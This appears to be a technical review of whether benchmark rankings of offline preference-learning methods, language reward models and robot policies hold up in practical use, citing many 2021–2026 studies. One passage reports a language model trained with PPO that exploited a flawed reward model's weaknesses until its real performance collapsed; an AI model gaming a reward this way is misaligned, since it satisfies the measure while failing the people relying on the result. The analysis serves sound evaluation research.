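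They also tuned most of the algorithms separately for each dataset and reward, using the true score. This may overstate how well a wrong reward would work for a user, but it matters less for judging the benchmark, because researchers often tune their learned rewards the same way.

A suite's rules for ending episodes can change whether its tasks are valid tests of a learned reward. Li and colleagues altered the Meta-World tasks so that success ended the episode. ATAC then opened a door every time with either the true or the zero reward, but when the task was to insert an object by hand, its success rate fell from 80% with the true reward to 36% with the zero reward. They note that the original Meta-World data generally lack the helpful bias, because successful and failed recordings all last 500 steps.

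### Comparisons that still use the doubtful tasks

Researchers still rank preference learning methods on D4RL's running tasks. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares nine methods on four Hopper and Walker2d datasets and four Meta-World tasks, starting from ten labelled pairs of clips per task. The paper's method, VOTP, uses a video model to extend those labels to thousands of unlabelled pairs. The comparison includes agents trained on the true reward but none trained on a zero reward.

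A zero-reward score would be especially useful for the medium-expert Walker2d data. Li and colleagues scored 106.2 on this data using a zero reward with IQL, the offline algorithm that Luu and colleagues use for VOTP. Four of the nine methods, including VOTP, scored between 103.2 and 109.7, so their learned rewards may have contributed little. The other five scored between 31.2 and 92.4, which suggests that a method can do worse than a zero reward. The two experiments differ in detail, so only a zero-reward run within the same experiment could settle this. On the other three running datasets, IQL scored much lower with a zero reward than with the true one, although deleting the falls may have caused part of the drop.

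The algorithms rank quite differently on the D4RL and Meta-World halves of the comparison. VOTP has the highest average on both, but Kendall's τ between the two orders is only 0.19. P-IQL, which learns from the ten labelled pairs alone, comes fourth on D4RL and last on Meta-World. APPO, which treats learning as a game between a policy and a model of the environment, comes last on D4RL and third on Meta-World. Invalid tasks could be one cause, but the two halves also differ in their robots, data and scoring.

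Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) took the warning into account in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that most papers on offline preference learning had tested on D4RL, and they built new datasets from Meta-World and the DeepMind Control Suite on which the survival instinct should not be enough to succeed. Existing methods failed to learn many of these tasks properly even with a large number of comparisons. That leaves room for better methods to stand out, although the difficulty of the tasks doesn't by itself make them valid tests.

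Another approach is to set opposite goals for the same robot and data. Shin and colleagues recorded 1,000 episodes of random behaviour with a pole hinged to a cart, then used comparisons to teach one agent to spin the pole clockwise and another to spin it anticlockwise. On average, the first agent spun the pole the right way for 128 of 200 steps and the second for 190, compared with about 72 in each direction in the recordings. An agent that ignored the reward would behave the same way in both tests, so it could not do well on both. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* includes similar pairs, such as running forwards and backwards.

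### Whether the teacher's errors change the ranking

Even on a valid task, the ranking may depend on who makes the comparisons. Most experiments use a program that always prefers the clip with the higher true reward. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, present a suite with more realistic simulated teachers. It has two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, and the agent can interact with the environment as it learns. The teachers are:

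| Teacher | How it compares two clips |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the higher total reward |
| Stoc | Chooses at random, with probabilities from the Bradley–Terry model |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Declines to answer if neither clip earns enough reward |
| Equal | Calls the clips equal if their totals are close |
| Myopic | Gives less weight to earlier steps, by a factor of 0.9 per step |

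The Myopic teacher makes systematic errors. If one clip earns a reward of 3 ten steps before its end and another earns 2 at its last step, the first has the higher total. But the Myopic teacher discounts the first reward to 3 × 0.9¹⁰ = 1.05, so it tends to prefer the second clip. More answers from the same teacher could average out random mistakes but would not correct this bias.

Lee and colleagues compared PrefPPO and PEBBLE over ten runs, with hyperparameters tuned for each environment. PrefPPO is an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method, while PEBBLE reuses old experience after relabelling it with the latest reward estimate. PEBBLE did better in most environments. Both often did badly with the Mistake and Stoc teachers, so tests with a perfect teacher can overstate how well a method would work with people. On a difficult four-legged walking task, the Equal and Skip teachers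 were more useful than the Oracle, perhaps because the Oracle has to pick a winner even when two clips are almost equally good.

These results show that the teacher's errors change the scores, but they are weak evidence about the ranking because they compare only two algorithms. In a test by Shin and colleagues, six people taught an agent a goal in the medium maze by comparing clips. The method of choosing clips that had worked best with a perfect simulated teacher was again the best, with a return of 122.6, compared with 134.6 for the true reward.

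Simulated and human comparisons are not always interchangeable. Luu and colleagues used human comparisons for Hopper's medium-replay data because no method worked with simulated ones, even in large numbers. One possible reason is that Hopper gives a fixed bonus for every step the robot stays upright. As in DERAIL's EarlyTerm tasks, this bonus cancels out when a program compares two clips of equal length in which the robot never falls. A person watching the same clips can see if one robot is about to fall.

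## Rankings of reward models for language models

Suites for language reward models usually measure how often the reward model scores a good answer above the bad ones, without training an agent. This takes little compute, but a ranking by this measure is useful only if it also holds when developers use the reward models for best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning.

### How the suites score a reward model

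Most suites compare pairs of answers, but in most of RewardBench 2 the good answer must score higher than three bad ones. If a reward model got each pair right with probability 0.8 and its mistakes were independent, it would pass 0.8³ ≈ 51% of such tests. Real mistakes are not independent, since a good answer that is scored too low can lose to all three bad ones. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) includes both formats. Scores fell by 17.5% on average when the good answer had to score higher than several bad ones, and the gaps between reward models widened.

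*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents PPE, a two-part suite for evaluating reward models used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). One part uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models.

| Suite | What decides the right answer | Format |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Verified pairs, many from existing tests of language models | Pairs |
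| RM-Bench | RewardBench's prompts, with answers that vary in style and length | Pairs |
| RMB | GPT-4's ratings, on 49 kinds of request | Pairs, and one winner against several losers |
| PPE, human preference | 16,038 votes on Chatbot Arena | Pairs |
| PPE, correctness | Automatic checks of answers in mathematics, code and other fields | 32 answers per prompt, and pairs |
| RewardBench 2 | Checks by programs, language models and people | One good answer and three bad ones; one domain has several good answers |

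The ranking here also depends on how domain scores are combined. RewardBench 2 weights its six domains equally, although they range from 102 to 495 prompts. With these weights, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model acting as a judge, scores 79.5, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a small dedicated reward model, scores 78.4. If every prompt counted equally, the small model would lead by 84.4 to 80.4, because it does better in the three largest domains.

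### How far the suites agree

Malik and colleagues scored 17 of their own reward models on RewardBench 2 and four other tests. They report Pearson correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. The correlations are very high, but three of the 17 models are deliberately poor, because the team trained them on data with the preferences reversed. These three score between 6.1 and 41.4 on RewardBench 2, while the other 14 score between 49.8 and 72.6. The last column follows from the published scores of those 14:

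| Correlation of RewardBench 2 with | All 17 models | Without the three poor ones |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| RM-Bench | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| PPE, correctness | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| PPE, human preference | 0.89 | 0.46 |

Much of the agreement therefore concerns which models are terrible, and few developers need a benchmark suite to identify those. Among the 14 ordinary models, Kendall's τ is still 0.77 between RewardBench 2 and RewardBench, but only 0.29 between RewardBench 2 and PPE's human votes. Some disagreement with the votes is reasonable, since people may prefer an answer that is less correct.

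The 14 models are also similar, because one team trained them with the same code, from related language models and on two collections of comparisons. Agreement looks weaker among reward models from different developers. For five with published results on both RMB and PPE's correctness test, τ between the two rankings is 0.1. Five models are too few for a reliable estimate, but some of the reversals are large. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, built on Gemma 2, beats its 8-billion-parameter model, built on Llama 3.1, 75.8 to 73.1 on RewardBench 2. The smaller model wins 69.3 to 60.2 on RMB and 61 to 56 on PPE's correctness test.

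A suite's coverage can affect rankings as much as who built it. RMB tests helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and Zhou and colleagues found a correlation of −0.57 between the two rankings of the top ten reward models. For example, Eurus-RM-7B is the best dedicated reward model on helpfulness but average on harmlessness, while Starling-RM-34B is among the best on harmlessness but moderate on helpfulness. A suite with more harmlessness prompts would therefore favour Starling, even if every prompt were sound.

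### Signs of fitting to RewardBench

Malik and colleagues also compared RewardBench with its successor, using both their own reward models and leading ones from other developers. Scores on the two versions correlated less strongly for the outside models. They suspect that developers had fitted their models to the first version, which had been public for longer. The weaker correlation could also arise because leading models differ less in quality than a mixed group does, and a narrow range lowers a correlation.

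Their own experiments contain a more direct comparison. They trained reward models from the same language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with the same learning rate and a single pass through the data, and changed only the comparisons. One reward model learned from the Skywork collection, 80,000 comparisons that its makers selected from existing datasets. Two others learned from the Tulu collection of 270,000 comparisons. The last two rows give the average score on language tasks when the reward model is used for best-of-N sampling and for reinforcement learning with PPO:

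| Test | Skywork data | Tulu data (two models) |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.1 | 78.8 and 78.7 |
| RewardBench 2 | 65.8 | 60.0 and 58.9 |
| RM-Bench | 66.1 | 66.9 and 67.3 |
| PPE, correctness | 59.5 | 60.8 and 58.8 |
| PPE, human preference | 61.0 | 63.5 and 63.4 |
| Best-of-N sampling | 49.2 | 53.6 and 53.0 |
| PPO | 58.5 | 59.5 and 60.3 |

The Skywork data add more than eight points on RewardBench, about six on RewardBench 2 and nothing on RM-Bench, which uses RewardBench's prompts with different answers. The Skywork model does worse in both practical uses. One would expect this pattern if the data suited RewardBench in particular.

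The mismatch may also have an innocent explanation, since Skywork's data help most with safety and with keeping answers on topic, and RewardBench gives a lot of weight to safety and difficult chat. The two practical tests also favour the Tulu data, because Tulu 3 8B SFT generated the answers in the best-of-N test and some of the answers in the Tulu collection, and the PPO prompts came from that collection. Whatever the reason for the lead, the comparison shows that a reward model can lead by eight points on RewardBench and still give worse results in use.

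### Best-of-N sampling

Reward models rank in a fairly similar order on RewardBench 2 and in best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues had Tulu 3 8B SFT write 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, code, knowledge and instruction following. Each of 113 reward models then picked one answer per prompt. The correlation between a reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 and the average score of its picks was 0.87. If both sets of scores followed a normal distribution, this would correspond to a τ of about 0.67, which means that about five out of six pairs of reward models would be in the same order on both.

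Best-of-N sampling resembles the suite's own task, so a strong correlation is not surprising. In both, the reward model scores a fixed set of answers and only the top-scoring one counts. The resemblance is closest when the subject is also the same, and the suite's mathematics domain predicted results in mathematics and code especially well.

However, the 0.87 figure comes from a fairly weak language model's answers. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger models, but more of those models' 16 answers were correct, so the reward model's choice mattered less. With these models, even the results on different practical tests no longer correlated with one another. Developers who sample from a strong model on easy prompts may therefore see little difference between a reward model near the top of the ranking and one in the middle.

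Rankings can also depend on which language model wrote the answers. In a separate test with 977 prompts, reward models tended to rank answers from their own base model higher than other reward models did. The bias was slight, but it could change the order of two closely matched reward models when the answers come from a language model related to one of them.

Zhou and colleagues ran a similar check on RMB, with five answers per prompt and separate tests of helpfulness and safety. RMB's rankings correlated positively with the results, and comparing the preferred answer with several rejected answers generally predicted the results better than comparing pairs. RewardBench's rankings correlated poorly. Malik and colleagues, however, found that RewardBench tracked best-of-N results among their own 17 models, three of which were deliberately poor. The choice of reward models may explain part of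 the conflict, since Zhou and colleagues tested popular and high-scoring models, which are harder to tell apart.

### Reinforcement learning

Malik and colleagues then used the 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO. Before training, it averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The table groups the results by the language model and data behind each reward model, and gives the lowest and highest score in each group:

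| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-N | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, trained on Tulu data or both collections | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, trained on Skywork data only | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

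The three reward models built on Llama lead on RewardBench 2 and in best-of-N sampling, yet they barely improve the language model in PPO. Across all 17 reward models, RewardBench 2 results have a τ of 0.65 with best-of-N results but −0.12 with PPO results. Malik and colleagues attribute the difference to reward models working better in PPO when they are derived from the language model they train. Mismatched models can still be closely related, since Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model and differ only in their later training. The gap remained when the team weakened the penalty that keeps the trained model close to its starting point.

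Even within the best group, RewardBench 2 does not predict which reward model will do best after PPO. Among the group's nine reward models, 13 of the 36 pairs are in the same order on RewardBench 2 and after PPO, 22 are in opposite orders and one is tied, so τ is −0.25. For the same nine models, τ between RewardBench 2 and best-of-N results is 0.47.

If two rankings of nine models were unrelated, τ would have a standard deviation of 0.27. The PPO results also span only 1.2 points, and differences this small could easily come from chance, especially since Malik and colleagues report the best version of the language model saved during training. The negative value therefore does not mean that a lower score on the suite is better. The PPO results level off, with reward models that score 49.8 and 68.0 on RewardBench 2 leading to PPO scores of 60.2 and 60.4. A developer can use RewardBench 2 to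 spot a very bad reward model, but it gives little help in choosing among decent ones.

### Why a mistake can help in training

One reason for the different results is that reinforcement learning does not treat all mistakes alike. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO. In their simplest case, the number that determines an answer's probability grows at the rate

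π × (r − V),

where π is the answer's current probability, r is its reward and V is the average reward. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.01, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.2, and all other answers have a reward of −1. V is then −0.62. The rate is 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 for the best answer and 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284 for the mediocre one. The language model therefore moves toward the mediocre answer and can stay there for a very long time.

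Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 as well. V falls to −0.98, so the rate is 0.020 for the best answer and slightly below zero for the mediocre one. The mistake lowers the reward model's accuracy on a benchmark suite but speeds up training. In best-of-N sampling, the same mistake would usually do harm, because the best answer appears in only about 15% of sets of 16 answers. Otherwise, the mediocre answer would get the same score as the bad ones.

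Shang and colleagues trained four language models, with one to three billion parameters, using 13 reward models that covered a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, in place of the true reward. Spearman's correlation, which compares ranks, between the reward models' accuracy and the improvement stayed below 0.4 for every language model and was sometimes negative. Results were similar when they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2.

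They also tried a measure that doesn't penalize a mistake if all the bad answers score below the language model's average, since training would move the language model away from those answers anyway. This measure usually predicted the improvement better, but its correlation also stayed below 0.4. It depends on the language model, so one reward model can have a different score for each language model it might train, which a single public ranking cannot show.

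### Tests with other training methods and measures

Frick and colleagues used human votes to compare language models trained with nine popular reward models, all of which had high scores on RewardBench. Each reward model scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and the researchers used its scores to form pairs of better and worse answers. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each set of pairs by direct preference optimization (DPO), which generates no new answers during training. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on the resulting models and a few others that had not been trained this way.

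RewardBench scores correlated negatively with these results. The trained models' Arena scores ranged from 1172 to 1216, and a 44-point gap means that the better model wins about 56% of the votes. The untrained Llama scored 1178, so four of the nine reward models brought no detectable improvement. The range was narrow because Frick and colleagues deliberately chose reward models that are hard to tell apart. The negative correlation is a good reason not to use RewardBench to choose between models this similar, but it doesn't show that RewardBench ranks bad reward models above good ones.

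PPE did better, with a correlation of up to 0.77 for accuracy on human votes. But Frick and colleagues compared many measures and subjects against the same nine results, so the highest correlation will look good partly by luck. DPO may also need different qualities in a reward model than PPO does, since under DPO the language model can't search for new answers that exploit the reward model's weaknesses.

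Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, found what seems to be a real case of that danger. They compared two generative reward models, which write out their reasons before giving a verdict. The two models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, have almost the same accuracy on three suites: 74.1 and 74.7 on HelpSteer3, 87.9 and 88.5 on a version of RewardBench 2 split into pairs, and 65.2 and 65.1 on PPE's human votes. Lai and colleagues used each to train Qwen3-8B with PPO. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the language model's performance on other tests collapsed with RRM-32B, while it kept improving with Qwen3-14B.

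Their explanation is that RRM-32B often reaches the right verdict for a poor reason, such as preferring an answer for its bullet points when its real merit is sympathy. Their stricter score counts a correct verdict only if the stated reasons also match a reference explanation, as judged by Gemini 3 Pro. On HelpSteer3, Qwen3-14B scores 44.5 and RRM-32B scores 30.6. The stricter score has a correlation of 0.947 with performance after training, compared with 0.366 for ordinary accuracy.

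Both figures rest on only seven reward models, and the contrast depends heavily on RRM-32B. Without it, the published scores of the other six give correlations of 0.90 for the stricter score and 0.81 for ordinary accuracy. Excluding RRM-32B's collapse would be unfair to the stricter score, since developers want to predict such collapses, but one case can't establish how often the score would do so. Lai and colleagues also trained two of the seven models to give matching reasons, so the evidence for the new measure comes partly from their own method.

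*Personalized RewardBench* tests whether a reward model can recognise what a particular user wants. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared the suite's ranking of six reward models with their results in best-of-N sampling and PPO, using the very small Qwen2.5-0.5B as the language model. Spearman's correlation was 0.26 for best-of-N sampling and 0.37 for PPO. These values are higher than for two earlier personalised suites, but for six models with unrelated rankings the coefficient has a standard deviation of 0.45, so they are compatible with no relation. InternLM2-1.8B came last on the suite but second in both uses.

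These six reward models ranked almost identically under best-of-N and PPO, with a τ of 0.87, whereas in Malik and colleagues' experiment the two rankings differed greatly. None of the six was built on the language model that Ma and colleagues trained, so none had the advantage of shared lineage. All six improved the answers in best-of-N sampling, but two left the language model worse after PPO than before, perhaps because the team trained it without a penalty for moving away from its starting point.

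### Which ranking to use for which purpose

A developer who needs a reward model for best-of-N sampling has fairly good reason to try the top-ranked models on RewardBench 2 first, especially if the language model often gets the answer wrong and the prompts resemble those in the suite. Some evidence also supports using RMB this way. For reinforcement learning, a suite can help rule out very poor reward models, but none has reliably predicted the order of good ones across different language models. All of these training experiments used language models with at most eight billion parameters, so the conclusions are even less certain for the largest models.

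Malik and colleagues suggest training a reward model from one's own language model, using the data and settings of a high-scoring reward model. Their results include a test of this advice with two reward models, one built on Llama and one on Tulu, trained on the same combined data with the same settings. The Llama version scored 72.6 on RewardBench 2 and the Tulu version 68.0. After PPO training, Tulu scored 54.5 with the Llama version and 60.4 with the Tulu version.

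## Rankings of robot policies when test conditions change

Rankings of robot policies also need to hold in practical use. Researchers compare them mostly in simulation, but a real kitchen or workshop has different cameras, lighting and object positions. LIBERO is the most widely reported suite for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Its tests differ very little from its training data.

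### Scores near the ceiling

Each LIBERO task has a fixed list of 50 starting states. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these states vary in LIBERO-Object, a group of ten tasks in which a robot arm has to pick up a named item. In six of the tasks the item is in the same place in all 50 states, and in the other four it moves by at most 1.9 cm. All these positions are within 5 mm of the item's position at the start of a training demonstration, so a policy that has memorised a movement can score well.

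By 2026, most new policies succeeded in nearly every LIBERO test. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) lists four with average success rates between 97.1% and 98.6%. In *REKI* (Marrie, Pacaud and colleagues, 2026), most of the models compared scored between 97.6% and 99.4%.

A full test usually has 2,000 episodes, 50 for each of 40 tasks, so scores of 97.9% and 98.6% correspond to 42 and 28 failures. If failures are independent, the difference has a standard deviation of about √(42 + 28), or 8 failures, so a lead of 14 is weak evidence that one policy is better. A policy with a true success rate of 98.2% would beat one with a true rate of 98.0% only about two times in three, and near-ties like this lower τ even between two runs of the same suite. Chance variation is smaller at 98% than at 50%, but the differences between policies shrink even more.

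Small differences in procedure can affect scores as much as chance does. Ide and colleagues found that the evaluation program in one version of LeRobot, a robotics software library, skips a starting state after each success, so the states it tests depend on the results. The model π0.5 averaged about 97.5% over LIBERO's four groups of tasks with this program, and about 96% on the full list of states. That difference is almost as large as the range of the four scores that Kadam and Parsa list.

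The ceiling also hides real differences. In *VLANeXt Family*, Wu, Liao and colleagues (2026) developed a policy called VLANeXt. Eight of their later designs scored between 96.2% and 99.0% on LIBERO's Spatial group, but between 78.9% and 93.1% on altered versions of the same tasks.

### Changing the scene

Two suites from 2025 alter the LIBERO tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests three models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, after changing the objects' appearance or positions, the wording of the instruction, the goal or the surroundings. In one example, the robot arm still reached for the target object's usual place after the object had been removed. When the objects in LIBERO's Goal group were moved, π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time and the other two never did. The standard test had hidden π0.5's advantage. But scores of 0% hide any difference between OpenVLA and π0, just as scores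 near 100% would.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, built 10,030 variants of the LIBERO tasks with seven kinds of change: object layout, camera view, the robot's starting pose, wording, lighting, background and image noise. They tested ten models on these variants. The success rates, in percent, include separate results for two kinds of change:

| Model | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus, all changes | Camera view | Robot's starting pose |
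|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all four groups together | 97.6 | 67.9 | 55.6 | 21.7 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 68.4 | 55.2 | 31.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.6 | 56.4 | 31.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera | 95.3 | 55.8 | 10.4 | 38.7 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 42.9 | 1.8 | 46.2 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 53.6 | 13.8 | 6.0 |
| NORA | 87.9 | 39.0 | 2.2 | 37.0 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 61.6 | 65.1 | 21.6 |
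| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 25.0 | 0.1 | 27.9 |
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 15.6 | 0.8 | 3.5 |

Every model scores 24 to 61 points lower on LIBERO-Plus than on LIBERO, but much of the ranking stays the same. Of the 45 pairs of models, 37 are in the same order on both suites, which gives a τ of 0.64. Three of the eight reversals are among the top three models, whose LIBERO scores differ by only half a point. Another four involve π0-FAST, which rises from eighth place to fourth.

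Rankings differ more between kinds of change than the total shows. τ between the last two columns, camera view and starting pose, is −0.11, so the two rankings are practically unrelated. π0-FAST comes first when the camera view changes and eighth when the robot's starting pose changes, and UniVLA does the opposite. The overall ranking therefore depends on how many variants of each kind the suite contains. For a user with a fixed camera and a robot that starts in varying poses, the last column is a better guide than the total.

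### Moving one object under controlled conditions

A policy may fail on an altered task because the change has made the task impossible. Ide and colleagues designed their test to avoid this. They moved the target item by 4 to 12 cm, in five ways for each of the ten LIBERO-Object tasks. They kept only the 27 of these 50 placements where a separate model, VLA-JEPA, succeeded at least 75% of the time. Each of the five models they compared had 60 attempts at each placement.

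They also varied the execution horizon. These policies predict a sequence of actions from each observation, and the horizon is the number of actions the robot carries out before the next observation. Ide and colleagues ran every model with a horizon of ten and with its default, which is 30 for X-VLA and 50 for the others. SmolVLA-LP is a version of SmolVLA with further training on LIBERO-Plus data. The success rates, in percent, were:

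| Model | Standard states, ten actions | Moved object, ten actions | Standard states, default | Moved object, default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA-LP | 98.5 | 61.0 | 87.2 | 16.4 |
| π0.5 | 98.2 | 89.5 | 85.7 | 40.2 |
| X-VLA | 97.8 | 22.1 | 99.0 | 22.3 |
| SmolVLA | 94.3 | 36.9 | 74.8 | 13.3 |
| π0 | 87.3 | 12.9 | 70.5 | 8.6 |

With ten actions, X-VLA and π0.5 score almost the same on the standard states but 67 points apart when the object is moved. The two rankings of the five models agree on eight of the ten pairs, for a τ of 0.6. They disagree on the order of SmolVLA-LP and π0.5 and of X-VLA and SmolVLA. Chance could explain both of those gaps on the standard states, so moving the object did not overturn any well-established lead. It mainly separated models whose scores had been bunched near the maximum. After correction for multiple comparisons, the differences are statistically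 significant for five of the ten pairs on the standard states and for all ten with moved objects.

With their default horizons, X-VLA leads π0.5 by 13 points on the standard states but trails it by 18 when the object moves. Both gaps are too large to be due to chance. Someone who ran the standard test with each model's released settings would conclude that X-VLA is clearly better, but the same test with a horizon of ten for both models would show a tie.

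LIBERO runs at 20 actions per second, so with a horizon of 50 the robot goes 2.5 seconds between observations and acts on old information. π0.5's own LIBERO example uses a horizon of only five. But giving every model the same short horizon can be unfair. On LIBERO's Long group, a horizon of five raised the scores of five models by 4 to 18 points over their defaults but cut X-VLA's from 91.0% to 58.2%. Among the five models that share a default of 50, switching to ten caused no clear ranking reversal in 40 pairwise comparisons across the four groups. The choice of horizon is more likely to change rankings when the models' defaults differ.

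The results might also depend on the use of VLA-JEPA to select the placements. Ide and colleagues therefore repeated the selection with each of the five models in turn and with other success thresholds. With a horizon of ten, the same model led in 90 of 92 comparisons. On a fresh set of placements, π0.5 beat X-VLA by 67.6 points. The evidence comes from one group of simulated tasks in which a single object moves, and it does not explain why X-VLA does so badly. X-VLA is the only one of the five that predicts absolute positions for the robot's hand instead of changes in position, but nobody has tested whether this is the cause.

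### Stray text in the instructions

LIBERO-Plus has a flaw that greatly lowered two models' scores. In 8,493 of its 10,030 variants, the suite's software ends the instruction with the settings used to generate the variant. For example, an instruction to put the alphabet soup in the basket can end with "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381". Users had already reported the problem and its effect on one model. Ide and colleagues measured the effect on ten models by removing the extra text and leaving the scene unchanged.

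SmolVLA gained 18 to 41 points, depending on the group of tasks, and SmolVLA-LP gained 28 to 52. None of the other eight models changed by more than 8.2 points. On the Object variants, SmolVLA-LP rose from 7.3% to 59.0% and from last place to sixth, while the other nine models kept their order relative to one another. τ between the two rankings is 0.82. Comparing only π0 and SmolVLA-LP would show a complete reversal, because π0's lead of 36.5 points became a deficit of 12.4. SmolVLA-LP also moved ahead of π0.5, but that result is less secure because it depended on the horizon and did not hold when the analysis accounted for many variants coming from the same few tasks.

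Ordinary words could also do the damage. When Ide and colleagues replaced the settings with the same number of ordinary words, SmolVLA-LP's success on a sample of the Object variants fell from 62.3% to 11.3%. On the unaltered LIBERO-Object tasks, just two irrelevant words lowered it from 87.4% to 11.4%. Some of the apparent weakness with new camera views or lighting was therefore a weakness with stray words. That may matter to someone whose instructions contain irrelevant remarks, but most of the variants are supposed to test something else.

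The flaw probably does not explain most of the reversals among Fei and colleagues' ten models. The later test included two of those models, and removing the text changed π0's scores by at most 8.2 points and OpenVLA-OFT's by at most 4.4. Nobody has reported the same check for π0-FAST, which caused half of the reversals.

A high score on the variants with reworded instructions can be misleading too. Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the Object tasks when they left the instruction blank, so its high score with reworded instructions did not show that it understood them. Policies can follow instructions when the task requires it. All ten tasks in LIBERO's Goal group share one scene. When Ide and colleagues gave eight models the instruction for a different task from the one being tested, the models completed the instructed task in 76% to 99% of episodes and never completed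 the original one. OpenVLA-OFT was not among the eight, so the difference may come from the models as well as the tasks.

### Adapting to the altered tests

Developers have started to adapt their models to LIBERO-Plus. Fei and colleagues released the test with more than 20,000 successful recordings from altered scenes. Training on these recordings raised the overall score of one version of OpenVLA-OFT from 67.9% to 79.5%, and its score on variants with a new camera view from 55.6% to 92.8%. *ROCKET* (2026) describes LIBERO-Plus as a resource for training as well as evaluation. If a table mixes models trained on these recordings with models trained only on the original LIBERO data, the ranking reflects differences in training data as well as in methods.

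Training on LIBERO-Plus data can also help on other tests. With a horizon of ten, SmolVLA-LP succeeded on 61.0% of Ide and colleagues' moved-object tests, compared with 36.9% for SmolVLA. But LIBERO-Plus also contains scenes with moved targets, so the challenge was not entirely new to SmolVLA-LP. π0.5, which was not trained on LIBERO-Plus data, did better than both.

Developers can also fit a model to a test without training it on the test's data. Wu and colleagues ran more than 500 experiments to design VLANeXt. They compared designs on LIBERO's Spatial group, then switched to the altered Spatial tasks once the designs' scores were too close to tell them apart. In *Is Success All You Need?*, Higham, Izzo and colleagues (2026) count it as a strength that VLANeXt's developers chose the recipe that did best on LIBERO-Plus. VLANeXt trained only on original LIBERO demonstrations, but its score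 of 83.9% is not independent of the test, because the developers used the test to help select the design.

The gain carries over to other tasks. VLANeXt had 57% fewer failures than OpenVLA-OFT on the altered Spatial tasks and 36% to 60% fewer on the other three groups, which played little part in VLANeXt's design. However, all four groups have the same seven kinds of change, so this comparison does not measure how well VLANeXt handles other kinds.

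Scores on LIBERO-Plus have risen quickly. The best of the original ten models reached 69.6% in 2025. A year later, *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8%, and Marrie and colleagues report 90.4% for their model, REKI. REKI's training includes randomly hiding cameras and altering the images. Leaving out either technique lowered its score by more than 20 points on variants with a new camera view. Both are sensible ways to make a robot more robust. On a separate dual-arm suite with random lighting, backgrounds, clutter and table heights, REKI beat the next-best model pretrained only on public data by 10.1 points, so at least part of its progress is not specific to LIBERO-Plus.

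REKI scores 97.5% on LIBERO, slightly below most of its competitors, but it is one of the strongest models on altered scenes. LIBERO scores also understate the benefit of its pretraining, which added 1.0 point on LIBERO, 4.3 on LIBERO-Plus and 13.8 on the altered dual-arm tasks.

Scores labelled LIBERO-Plus can also come from different procedures. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) uses a 15% sample of the variants, or 1,506 tasks, with one attempt at each. At a success rate of 85%, the standard error is about 0.9 points, which is small enough to detect a ten-point gap but too large to rank models one point apart.

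Further training on the standard tasks can make a policy worse under changed conditions without lowering its standard score. Ide and colleagues trained π0.5 on 200 demonstrations of a single task, recorded by a scripted controller. Its success rate stayed at 100% on the standard states but fell from 93.3% to 34.7% with moved objects. Success with moved objects fell in all 21 combinations of task and training method they tried. The average loss was only 6.6 points when they used LIBERO's own human demonstrations, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the data.

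### Whether the simulated order holds on real robots

None of these altered suites is useful for choosing a real robot's policy unless its ranking also holds outside the simulator. SimplerEnv, a suite from 2024, addresses this by copying two real robot set-ups in simulation and matching their appearance and control. Its measure of agreement, the mean maximum rank violation, takes into account how much a wrong order matters. If the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order, the violation is

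|Rᵢ − Rⱼ|,

where R is the success rate on the real robot. If the order is right, the violation is 0. The measure takes the largest violation for each policy and averages these values over all policies.

Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 50% and 45% of the time on a real robot. If the simulator swaps only the last two, the policies' largest violations are 0, 0.05 and 0.05, with a mean of 0.03. If it swaps only the first two, the largest violations are 0.30, 0.30 and 0, with a mean of 0.20. Kendall's τ is 0.33 in both cases, although swapping the first two would lead a user to choose a much worse policy.

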